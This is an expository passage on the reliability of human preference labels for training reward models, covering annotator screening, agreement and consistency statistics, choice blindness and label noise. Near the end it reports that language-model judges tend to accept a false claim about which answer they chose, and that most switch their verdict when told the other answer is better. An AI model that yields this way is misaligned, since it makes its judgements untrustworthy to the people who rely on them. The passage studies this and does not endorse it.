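Asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer gives more information than asking only which one they prefer. Under the *HelpSteer2-Preference* rules, "much better" fits a pair in which one answer is correct and the other isn't, while "slightly better" requires that both be equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. The researchers tested a reward-model loss that multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3), so a pair marked "much better" counts as much as three copies of a pair marked "slightly better". A difference in length alone should usually earn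 a 1, so this loss gives more weight to factual errors and less to style preferences. The reward model trained this way scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 91.5 for the ordinary loss. RewardBench doesn't isolate the effect of length, so the scores don't show whether a weaker preference for long answers caused the gain.

Ratings of single answers are coarser than direct choices. In 45.5% of the HelpSteer2 pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them. The two measures were otherwise close, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness.

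*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods more directly, though with paintings. Fifteen experts, five per category, judged 150 Chinese paintings using both 1–5 ratings and pairwise choices that allowed ties. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when derived from pairwise choices (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than from ratings (0.697). The experts made many more pairwise judgements than ratings, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the numbers. One expert's 3 may be another's 4, whereas choosing between two paintings doesn't require a shared scale.

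Pairwise choices do not determine the zero point and spacing of the scores, so Zhao and colleagues set these using the paintings on which experts' ratings agreed. It is uncertain how much of the gain in consistency from pairwise choices carries over to chat answers. People can take in a painting at a glance but need minutes to read a 600-word answer, and annotators may skim long texts when comparing them.

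Rating each attribute separately comes closest to recording why an annotator preferred an answer. The InstructGPT contractors answered eleven yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it contained made-up information, but none was about length. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the predecessor of HelpSteer2, about 200 annotators scored each answer's verbosity as well as its helpfulness, so researchers can check whether annotators found wordier answers more helpful. The correlation between the two scores was 0.26 in HelpSteer and 0.06 in HelpSteer2.

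Annotators may still have cared about length despite that low figure, because the verbosity scale combines useful detail with repetition. Detail could raise helpfulness while repetition lowers it, and the two effects could nearly cancel out. The *HelpSteer2* annotators also had separate checkboxes for repeated, irrelevant and missing information. Analyzing those together with the verbosity score could distinguish padding from detail better than the score alone.

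### Screening annotators

Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors with a test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, so candidates who shared the researchers' taste in length had a better chance of passing. The team later hired a second group without the test, and that group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. This suggests the screening didn't produce the main result, but it doesn't show whether the two groups wanted answers of the same length.

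For the HelpSteer datasets, candidate annotators took a training course and completed trial assignments before joining. *HelpSteer3-Preference* also required specialists to have a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code, and fluency for other languages. Expertise probably helps annotators notice errors in a long answer, but it may also make them impatient with explanations a beginner would need.

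HelpSteer3's annotators were allowed to search the web but not to use language models, and the contractors who supplied them took measures to enforce this. An annotator who copied a chatbot's verdict would be recording the chatbot's length preferences as human ones.

Researchers can also check annotators during the work. An attention check is an item with an instruction that only a careful reader will follow, and a trap pair sets a sound answer against an obviously bad one. If the sound answer is always longer, an annotator can pass every trap pair by picking the longer answer without reading. Researchers can also set a minimum time per comparison, but a fixed minimum that catches careless work on short pairs misses it on long ones. Twenty seconds is enough to read two 19-word egg answers but not two answers of 250 words.

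Chatbot Arena can't test its voters in advance, so Chiang and colleagues propose looking for unusual voting patterns. Suppose model A has won 90 of 99 earlier votes against model B. A new vote for B gets a p-value of (1 + 9)/(99 + 1), or 0.10, which is unremarkable. Ten such votes in a row from the same address have a combined p-value below 0.001, which would look suspicious. The test uses the models' past results and not the text of their answers, so a voter who always picks the longer answer could go unnoticed where the model with longer answers usually wins.

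*HelpSteer2* excluded about half of its annotations after collecting them. Every annotation went through at least two human reviews, the contractor removed work by annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and the researchers applied their own filters. Consistent disagreement is a reasonable sign of careless work when questions have a right answer. But a careful annotator who prefers brief answers will also disagree with a group that prefers full ones, and agreement figures alone can't be used to tell that annotator from a careless one.

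### Replacing people with model judges

To use a model judge in place of an annotator, the researcher prompts it with the guidelines, the question and the two answers, and asks which answer is better. The researcher doesn't have to recruit or train anyone, and can have the model judge the same pair many times. In UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, GPT-4 scored four answers to each prompt for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Other researchers later turned the scores into comparisons by taking the answer with the highest average as the winner and one of the other three at random as the loser. Verbosity was not scored separately, so any bias GPT-4 had toward longer answers affected the averages without being measured.

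The order of the answers affects a model's judgments more than a person's. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares the gap of about 5 points between its two sides with earlier measurements of GPT-4 and Claude as judges, whose position bias ranged from 25% to 75%. Researchers can have a model judge each pair in both orders and keep only the results that agree, but this is harder with a person, who may remember the pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* also notes that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. If those answers are long, the resulting data will reward length even where the judge does not separately prefer long answers.

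A simulated user replaces even more of the procedure. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o the profile of each returning PRISM participant and had it write the prompts, hold the conversations and judge the answers. The simulation roughly reproduced the overall ranking of the four models. But it was much worse at predicting individual judgements than people's own repeated judgements were, showed a stronger position bias, and raised different topics from those participants chose. The amount of detail an answer needs depends on the question, so a simulated user can distort a study of length just by asking different questions.

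## How consistent the judgements are

Suppose ten annotators compare the short but complete answer about eggs with the long, informative one, and six choose the long one. A week later they see the same pair again. If the same six choose the long answer, the annotators have stable preferences that differ from person to person. If several people change their choice, they were probably guessing or liked both answers about equally. The first vote is 6 to 4 in both cases, so a researcher needs the repeat to tell them apart.

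Agreement is how often different annotators make the same choice on the same pair of answers. If ten annotators split 6–4, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of annotators (47%) agree. Test–retest consistency is how often one annotator makes the same choice when shown the same pair of answers again. Ten annotators with settled tastes who split 6–4 would be 100% consistent, while ten who tossed coins would be about 50% consistent, even though agreement would be nearly the same in both groups.

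Low agreement with high consistency therefore suggests that annotators have different tastes or read the guidelines differently. If consistency is low, the likely cause is indifference or noise, such as misreading or tiredness. Low consistency also reduces agreement, because two people with the same taste will differ whenever one of them makes a mistake. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" rather than "disagreement", since two different labels can both be right. With the egg answers, for example, a novice and an experienced cook may each have good reasons for their choice.

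### Agreement statistics

Raw agreement is the number of items on which two annotators give the same label, divided by the number of items. With two options, coin-tossing already produces 50%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the raw agreement. Pe is the agreement expected by chance, if each annotator chose at random but picked each option as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. If both annotators choose Response 1 half the time, Pe is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. An agreement of 63% then gives a kappa of (0.63 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.26, about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

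Kappa also depends on how the researcher labels the choices. Two annotators who ignore the content and independently pick the longer answer 75% of the time agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs. If the researcher assigns sides at random and records "Response 1" or "Response 2", each side gets half the choices, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.25. If the researcher records "longer" or "shorter" instead, chance agreement is 62.5% and kappa is 0. With side labels, a shared preference for length can therefore produce nearly the same kappa as the 63% example without any agreement about content.

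Plain kappa treats all disagreements on a rating scale as equally serious. On a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", it penalises "B slightly better" against "B much better" as heavily as a disagreement between the two ends. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights, the penalty grows with the number of steps between the ratings, so a disagreement between opposite ends of this scale is penalised four times as heavily as one between neighbouring points. With quadratic weights, it is penalised 16 times as heavily. A quadratic kappa can therefore be high even when annotators seldom choose exactly the same point.

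Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two labels, for example 0 or 1 for unordered categories and the squared difference for scores. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, so it suits datasets where each person sees only some of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa also handles several annotators, but it needs the same number of labels on every item. None of these statistics can be calculated from ordinary Chatbot Arena votes, because each user votes on answers to their own prompt.

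Researchers often describe agreement values as "fair", "moderate" or "substantial". James's guide to agreement statistics, *Counting on Consensus* (2026), notes that the cut-offs for these labels are not universally accepted and recommends reporting confidence intervals. The kind of task also matters. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) re-examined 14 studies in which people coded texts for a concept. Alpha averaged 0.61 in the seven studies with higher agreement and 0.28 in the other seven.

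### Agreement in preference data

The best-known figures, now several years old, come from Ouyang and colleagues. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data had passed a screening test, and they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, hired without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), so contractors did not need the screening to reach this level of agreement.

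*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time on the company's helpful-and-harmless dataset. The InstructGPT figures, in contrast, compare contractors with one another. Anthropic also did not filter workers by agreement, and judged the most prolific ones mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were. The ten-point gap could come from the annotators, the prompts or the choice of whom to compare.

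A raw agreement rate also doesn't show whether annotators preferred opposite answers or disagreed only about whether one answer was better. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared highly educated in-house annotators, who had been through several rounds of training, with external annotators from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of answers from the same model, marking one answer as better or the two as equal. They gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group chose a winner and the other marked a tie. When the researchers considered only better-or-worse verdicts, the groups agreed on 77% and gave opposite verdicts on 6.5%. The rest are presumably pairs that one group marked as a tie.

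Two rounds of labelling can produce similar totals but disagree on many individual items. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), researchers labelled 400 items from the Anthropic data a second time as unhelpful, harmful or acceptable. The first round had 184 unhelpful items and the second 183, yet kappa was only 0.50. With totals like these, that kappa implies about 70% raw agreement, so roughly 120 items changed category. Similarly, two groups of annotators could each choose the longer answer 60% of the time and still disagree about which questions need a longer answer.

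Developers can raise agreement by changing the rules. In quality checks for *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, crowdworkers' agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months, partly because the researchers replaced overly simple criteria for harmlessness. Clearer rules can remove real confusion, but a rule that breaks ties in favour of the shorter answer would also raise agreement, even though the crowdworkers' own preferences would stay the same.

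Asking about one quality at a time also makes judgements more consistent. In an experiment for *DMoERM* (2024), three annotators ranked one set of creative-writing answers directly. For another set, they first scored five qualities, including readability and richness of content, and then gave an overall preference. They agreed more on the single qualities than on the direct overall preferences, and scoring the qualities first also improved their agreement on the overall preference. One likely reason is that a direct choice leaves each person to decide how to weigh richness against readability.

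More recent pairwise studies are still far from full agreement:

- For *SHARD* (2026), three crowdworkers judged each of 50 pairs for helpfulness and could call a tie. Kappa was 0.48. All three chose different options on only one pair, whereas workers choosing evenly at random among three options would do so on about 22% of pairs.
- For *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people judged each of 400 pairs of replies in dementia-care conversations. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52 and Krippendorff's alpha 0.59. The two would be almost equal if both treated labels as unordered, so alpha probably gave partial credit when one person called a tie and another chose a side.

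Both figures come from pairs of answers that varied in content as well as in style, such as length and layout, so these studies cannot show whether people agree less about style.

Language models agree with one another more often than people do when judging answers. In *TaP* (2025), models judging 300 pairs agreed over 90% of the time. That makes their labels easier to reproduce, but models that share a bias toward long answers would also agree.

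### A repeat test three days later

Studies report agreement between people far more often than consistency within one person. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, argue that researchers should measure both. Most existing preference data cannot be used to measure consistency within one person because, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out, widely used datasets seldom have the same person rate the same answer twice. PRISM has a few such cases, including a participant who rated the same answer 87 and then 54.

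*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeat test on chat answers. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, so they did not have to guess what a stranger wanted. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to personal information about the participant and one without. Participants used a five-point scale, with "about the same" in the middle, to indicate which answer they would prefer to receive.

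Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, giving 75 repeated comparisons. The researchers counted a match when the participant preferred the same answer both times, even if the strength of the preference had changed.

| First choice | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
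| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The researchers selected pairs with substantial differences, so nearly identical answers are unlikely to explain the changes of mind. They considered the slight preferences too unreliable, so they tested their reward model only on pairs where the first choice was "much better".

Testing only on strong preferences makes the test less noisy, but it could remove many judgements of style. If people mostly mark an answer as "slightly better" when length decides their choice, the test will include few of those choices.

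### The accuracy ceiling

Inconsistency limits how well any model can predict choices. Suppose a person has a usual preference on every pair and follows it with probability p, where p is at least 0.5. On a repeated pair, the two choices match if the person follows the usual preference both times or departs from it both times. The chance of a match is

p² + (1 − p)²

The observed repeat rate of 68% gives p = 0.8, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A predictor that knew every usual preference would score 80%, because it would be wrong only when the person departed from theirs. This is higher than the repeat rate because the repeat rate compares two judgements, either of which can depart from the usual preference, while the predictor is scored against only one.

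The same equation implies that even a perfect predictor would match only about 85% of the "much better" choices and 71% of the "slightly better" ones. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices, which its developers describe as approaching the test–retest rate of 73.9%. By this calculation, the model was still about 12 points below a perfect predictor.

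The 80% figure assumes that p is the same for every pair, which is unlikely. For example, people might always make the same choice on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. They would still repeat their choice 68% of the time (36% plus half of 64%), but the best possible predictor would then be right only 68% of the time. If p varies between pairs, the highest possible accuracy is between 68% and 80%.

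The calculation also assumes that the two choices are independent apart from the usual preference. Participants would look more consistent than they were if they remembered their first choice, or if they habitually chose the left answer and the sides stayed the same. They would look less consistent if their taste changed during the three days. Ties would also lower the match rate, because the researchers counted a match only when the same answer won twice. A participant who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" would therefore count as a mismatch without having switched sides. If 10 of the 24 mismatches were ties, the match rate among the remaining 65 comparisons would be 78%, and the ceiling would rise to about 88%.

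Even if all these assumptions hold, the sample is too small to estimate the ceiling precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the match rate is about 57% to 77%, which puts the ceiling between 68% and 87%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences makes sense, but with only 46 strong and 29 slight preferences, it could easily be due to chance.

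The same arithmetic shows why agreement alone isn't enough to tell how far tastes differ. If two people have the same usual preference and each follows it 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of pairs. If their usual preferences are opposite, they agree on 32%. An overall agreement of 63% would then mean they had opposite preferences on 14% of pairs, but if they always followed their usual preferences, it would mean opposite preferences on 37%. The 80% figure can't be assumed for other datasets. The InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73% of the time, which would be impossible if each followed their usual preference only 80% of the time on every pair.

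A model that predicts the majority's choice can match it more often than two individuals match each other, because combining several people's choices cancels some of their mistakes. Agreement between people is therefore not a strict upper limit for models, as James notes. In the dementia-care study, a model judge gave the same label as the majority of the three raters on 81.3% of pairs.

### Noticing a style and preferring it

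*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that people notice the same differences in style, so differences in what they notice may not explain why they disagree about it. Eight annotators rated the similarity of 90 pairs of answers, with three annotators per pair. They first gave an overall rating from 1 (very different) to 5 (nearly identical). A day later they separately rated similarity of meaning and similarity of form, which included layout, sentence construction and tone. The researchers had edited some answers to vary the headings, bullet points, openings and closings while keeping the content the same.

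Krippendorff's alpha was 0.606 for form, 0.373 for overall similarity and 0.329 for meaning. Two annotators were within one point of each other in 84.1% of form comparisons and 81.5% of meaning comparisons, so the lower alpha for meaning does not reflect large disagreements. Answers tended to look alike in form when both or neither used lists and, to a lesser extent, when they were similar in length. Annotators can see these features at a glance, but they have to read two long answers carefully to compare their meaning.

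The annotators had instructions to judge only how alike the answers were, not which was better. Two people can both give a pair of egg answers a 1 for form, because one is a bulleted list and the other a paragraph, yet prefer different answers. High agreement on form therefore doesn't show whether people share a preference, but it does make it less likely that annotators disagree about style because they fail to see the difference.

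### Repeated, reversed and identical pairs

A dataset can include its own reliability checks. The simplest is a repeated pair, shown to the same annotator again after enough other items that the first showing is hard to remember. Swapping the sides the second time helps distinguish a preference for one answer from a habit of choosing one side. An identical-answer check shows the same text on both sides, and an attentive annotator should call it a tie. The table shows how four kinds of annotator would respond when ties are allowed.

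| Annotator's behaviour | Repeat, same order | Repeat, sides reversed | Identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady preference | Same answer | Same answer | Tie |
| Always picks the left side | Same answer | Other answer | Left |
| Picks a side at random | Same answer half the time | Same answer half the time | Left or right |
| Always picks the longer answer | Same answer | Same answer | Tie |

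The last row shows a serious gap for anyone studying length. An annotator who picks the longer answer without reading either one passes all three checks, just as a careful annotator does. Catching this habit requires trap pairs in which the longer answer is the bad one. Without a tie option, a single check with identical answers reveals nothing because the annotator has to pick one, but repeatedly picking the same side would still be suspicious.

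Qiu and colleagues used all of these ideas. Each annotator saw three pairs a second time with the sides reversed, at least 12 items after the first showing. They gave the same rating in 18 of 24 cases for form and 19 of 24 for meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point. They gave identical answers the top score in 46 of 48 cases. Agreement between annotators about meaning was fairly low, but each annotator was highly consistent, which suggests that they had different but stable standards for when two answers mean the same thing. This is weak evidence because there were only 24 repeats, all in the same session. Reversing the sides is also an easier test for similarity than for preferences, because two answers are equally similar whichever comes first.

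Repeating questions can also protect careful annotators with unusual tastes, whom a filter based on agreement might remove. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of which actions people want from household and other robots, measures each participant's reliability from their own repeated answers. Every participant answers the same 20 scenarios twice, and the score is the share of possible actions for which they make the same decision both times. For chat answers, this method would keep an annotator who reliably prefers 40 words to 250, no matter how many others prefer 250, but it would also keep one who always picks the longer answer without reading.

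## Whether a recorded choice expresses a preference

An annotator can choose the longer answer twice out of habit, or change their mind for good reasons. Consistency is evidence of a preference, but it doesn't settle whether there is one. A developer who trains on a choice between two answers assumes that:

1. the annotator has a preference between them;
2. the task records that preference and not something else;
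3. the preference would survive a change of wording, order or occasion.

Developers usually also assume that disagreements between people average out, but that question only arises if the individual choices mean something.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that all three assumptions often fail, especially when annotators judge values or unfamiliar topics. In a well-known 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on some political issues, people's answers at different times were only weakly related. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion.

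An annotator who has no preference between two chat answers still clicks on one, so researchers can't tell from a single click whether the annotator had a preference. The choice may also depend on the conditions of the comparison, including the time, the wording of the question and the order of the answers. A developer usually has one response under one set of conditions. To find out whether it expresses a preference, researchers have to present the same pair under different conditions and see whether the choice changes.

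Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four kinds:

| Kind of response | Where it comes from | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but answers anyway | Large swings on content that gives no reason for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | Changes with wording or context | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
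| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads the task or the answer | Illogical ratings, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real taste or value, possibly a weak one | Stable across occasions and wordings | Use it for training |

Repeating or rewording a question won't expose every problem. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean easy to act on. Both can be consistent, but they will seem to have opposite tastes in length because they are answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviews, or statistical tests of whether a question works the same way in different groups.

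### Ratings that change with the occasion or the wording

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in the PRISM data in which a participant had rated nearly the same thing twice. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136, but the answers were identical in only 65, so in about half the participant may have noticed a real difference. An appendix gives a higher rate, 54.9%, based on nearly 44,000 pairs. If this larger pool includes pairs of different answers to one prompt, different scores may just mean that one answer was better. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

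The strongest evidence is 44 cases in which one person gave clearly different scores to the same model's identical answer to the same prompt. The researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which is hard to explain by taste. Another gave both 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which can seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another. A third gave both 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt.

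These proportions can't show how common each kind of response is, because the researchers classified only inconsistent cases. They also relied on their own view of whether a topic gives people anything to prefer, which probably explains why all 18 small-talk cases were classified as non-attitudes. Ratings may also be less stable than choices, because a participant might rate the same greeting 10 beside three better replies and 100 when it is the best on the screen. If all of a participant's ratings shift by 40 points between sessions, the choice between two answers stays the same.

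The researchers tested the effect of wording using PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to the same request in other technical terms. Large gaps were much rarer for the pair about Goldman Sachs executives (5%) than for the two technical pairs (22% and 24%). Some annotators may not have recognised that the technical requests were equivalent.

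The more consistent half of the annotators also rated the prompts as more harmful, by about 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, they count 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half is kept and 11 when only the less consistent half is kept, but don't explain how these counts relate to the percentage.

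Their measure of inconsistency in that analysis is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who rates a mild prompt low and a severe one high can therefore look inconsistent. Similarly, a person who wants one line about the largest planet and a page about mortgages would look inconsistent about length. The researchers leave open whether filtering on this measure would improve a reward model.

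### Where short against long falls

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other, and that comparing two concrete answers can be more direct than answering the abstract questions in political surveys. One of the two short egg answers, for example, is clearly better because only it gives the cooking time.

The choice between the short complete answer and the long informative one is less clear. Someone standing at the stove may want the 19-word answer, while someone who lives in the mountains needs the sentence about altitude. A hired annotator isn't cooking an egg and must imagine a reader. They may choose the long answer if they notice the sentence about altitude, or the short one if they have just read ten long answers. They have real reasons in both cases, so this looks most like a constructed preference. Someone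 who asked the question to cook an egg probably has a firmer preference.

A weak preference for more or less detail seems hard to distinguish from no preference at all. In their coding notes, Ghafouri and colleagues say that someone could conceivably want more or less detail in a factual answer, such as one about geocaching, a treasure-hunting hobby, but that this preference would be weakly grounded. Yet when one participant rated an accurate geocaching answer both 89 and 15, the researchers classified this as a non-attitude because nothing about the answer's quality explained the gap.

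In many comparisons of a short and a long answer, the answers also differ clearly in quality. If the long answer repeats itself, or the short one leaves out the cooking time in a recipe, the choice may express a real preference even though length is the most visible difference. The choice is doubtful when both answers are correct and complete and the longer one adds something that only some readers want. These comparisons would also be the most useful for learning how long people like answers to be.

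### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

An annotator's first impression of an answer can affect what they record, even when they are asked to judge something else. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They instructed language models to answer in different tones, had crowdworkers mark the answers that contained factual errors, and checked a sample themselves.

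| Tone of the answers | Answers with errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most, even though the crowdworkers had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be chance, but the gap between the researchers' and crowdworkers' results is too large for that. Length may also have played a part, because the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The models date from 2023, so these error rates don't apply to current ones, though people may still trust a confident tone more.

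In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed annotators answers that belonged to a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked them as irrelevant, but also marked more of them as factually wrong, although a wrong prompt doesn't make a statement false. They seem to have let their overall impression of an answer affect their ratings of its specific qualities. In the same way, annotators could rate a long answer as more accurate because it looks thorough.

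Questions asked before an overall judgement also affect that judgement. One group of annotators checked each answer for a list of errors and then gave an overall score, while another gave only the overall score. The first group's scores were more closely correlated with the errors on the list. Asking annotators about padding before they choose between answers would probably lead them to give padding more weight, so the resulting labels would partly reflect the design of the form.

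### Swapped choices

People can fail to notice when someone reverses their choices, which is known as choice blindness. In a 2005 experiment, psychologists secretly swapped two photographs after people had chosen between the faces in them, and people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. We might expect annotators to notice such reversals if they have reasons for their choices. Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with chat answers in *Aligning to Illusions*.

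Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed only the selected answer and asked the participant to explain why it was better. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the rejected answer, labeled as the participant's choice. Participants did not report 182 of the 200 swaps (91%). Thirty-nine people reported none of their four, although nine of them described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

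Wu then had language models classify each explanation by which answer it described, and checked the results by hand.

| The explanation | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Describes the answer the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Describes the swapped-in answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Fits either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

In one of the 42 cases in the third row, a participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The swapped-in answer called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Another participant praised a clear list of steps, though the answer they had chosen contained no list. Developers who ask annotators for written reasons should be careful with comments such as "more detailed" or "better organised", because people can sincerely write them about an answer they rejected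 a moment earlier.

In the 69 cases in the second row, however, participants missed or ignored the swap but still described the merits of their original choice, perhaps from memory and without rereading the page. They seem to have had a reason for that choice that they still held after the swap, so missing a swap doesn't prove that the first choice was arbitrary. A person can choose for a good reason and then forget which answer they chose, especially if neither answer matters to them. Testing whether the choices were stable would have required showing the same pairs again, which Wu lists as future work.

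Annotation platforms record the original click, so the 91% is also not an error rate for preference data. The sample was small, and the pairs came from a 2022 dataset of answers that were often poor by current standards. Participants agreed with the dataset's own labels only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing, so they may have had little reason to prefer either answer in many pairs. They also saw only one answer on the explanation page, whereas annotation platforms often keep both on screen.

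Replacing people with model judges does not remove the problem. Wu told 15 language models that they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected. Nine accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials when they could reread their earlier reasoning. Without that reasoning, acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15, from 1.5% to 51.7% for DeepSeek-R1. When the prompt instead said that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model switched in 91.4% of trials.

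### Training on flipped labels

Wu also tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model. Wu took about 160,800 pairs from the same dataset, swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of them, and trained two small networks, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The test pairs kept their original labels.

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Correlation of score with length (Pearson) |
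|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

Accuracy barely fell until the labels were close to random. The reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen answer outscores the rejected one, fell much faster. For the smaller network, it halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped, and for the larger network, when 32.6% were flipped.

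The Bradley–Terry formula explains the difference. If people choose answer A with probability p and a share s of the labels is flipped at random, A wins in the data with probability

0.5 + (p − 0.5)(1 − 2s)

With p = 0.8 and s = 0.3, the probability that A is recorded as the choice is 0.62. A is still the more likely choice, so an ideal reward model still ranks the pair correctly, but the score difference drops from 1.39 to 0.49. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so a developer who checks only accuracy can miss most of this drop.

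Wu describes the correlation between length and reward as growing from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped, but the first figure is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely scores follow length along a straight line, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order. The Pearson correlation rises to 0.29 and then drops to 0.15 when half the labels are flipped and all the scores are close to zero. The Spearman correlation is highest at that point, so longer answers still tend to score slightly higher.

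When half the labels are flipped at random, they contain no information about length, so this ordering can't reflect the annotators' taste. It presumably comes from the network or its training. Wu suggests that a network relies more on surface features when the labels are less informative, and the rise up to 30% fits this explanation. If Wu is right, labeling mistakes unrelated to length could still strengthen a reward model's preference for long answers. Two small networks and one dataset are not enough to show that larger reward models behave this way.

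Flipped labels changed the model's rankings most when they fell on close calls. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller network reversed its original ranking on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the flipped pairs had the largest margins and about 20% when they were picked at random. Choices between two good answers of different lengths are probably often close calls, so unreliable judgements of length could have an outsized effect.

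Wu also used the reward models for best-of-N selection, with up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on clean labels. The model trained with half the labels flipped picked answers that were no better than random ones. Its own scores for its picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew, but the maximum of a larger set of scores tends to be higher even if the scores are meaningless.

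### Unstable choices as averages

A defender of preference training can accept most of these findings and still use the data. In a random-utility model, the value a person sees in an answer varies around an average from one occasion to the next, and the model estimates that average. If an annotator chooses the long answer on 75% of occasions, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a score 1.1 points higher than the short one. A developer can measure this weak preference and train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to interpret constructed preferences.

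Averaging recorded choices can't recover a preference that doesn't exist. It also can't remove variation that depends on something the reward model should ignore, such as which answer came first.

For length, the first exception matters most when people without a preference don't choose at random. Suppose that 40 of 100 annotators have a real preference, with 20 on each side, and that the other 60 have none. If those 60 choose at random, the votes split about 50–50, and the reward model correctly scores the two lengths equally. If two-thirds of them pick the longer answer because it looks like more work went into it, the votes split 60–40. The reward model then gives the longer answer a 0.4-point advantage, though the people with a preference are evenly split. Adding more annotators of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

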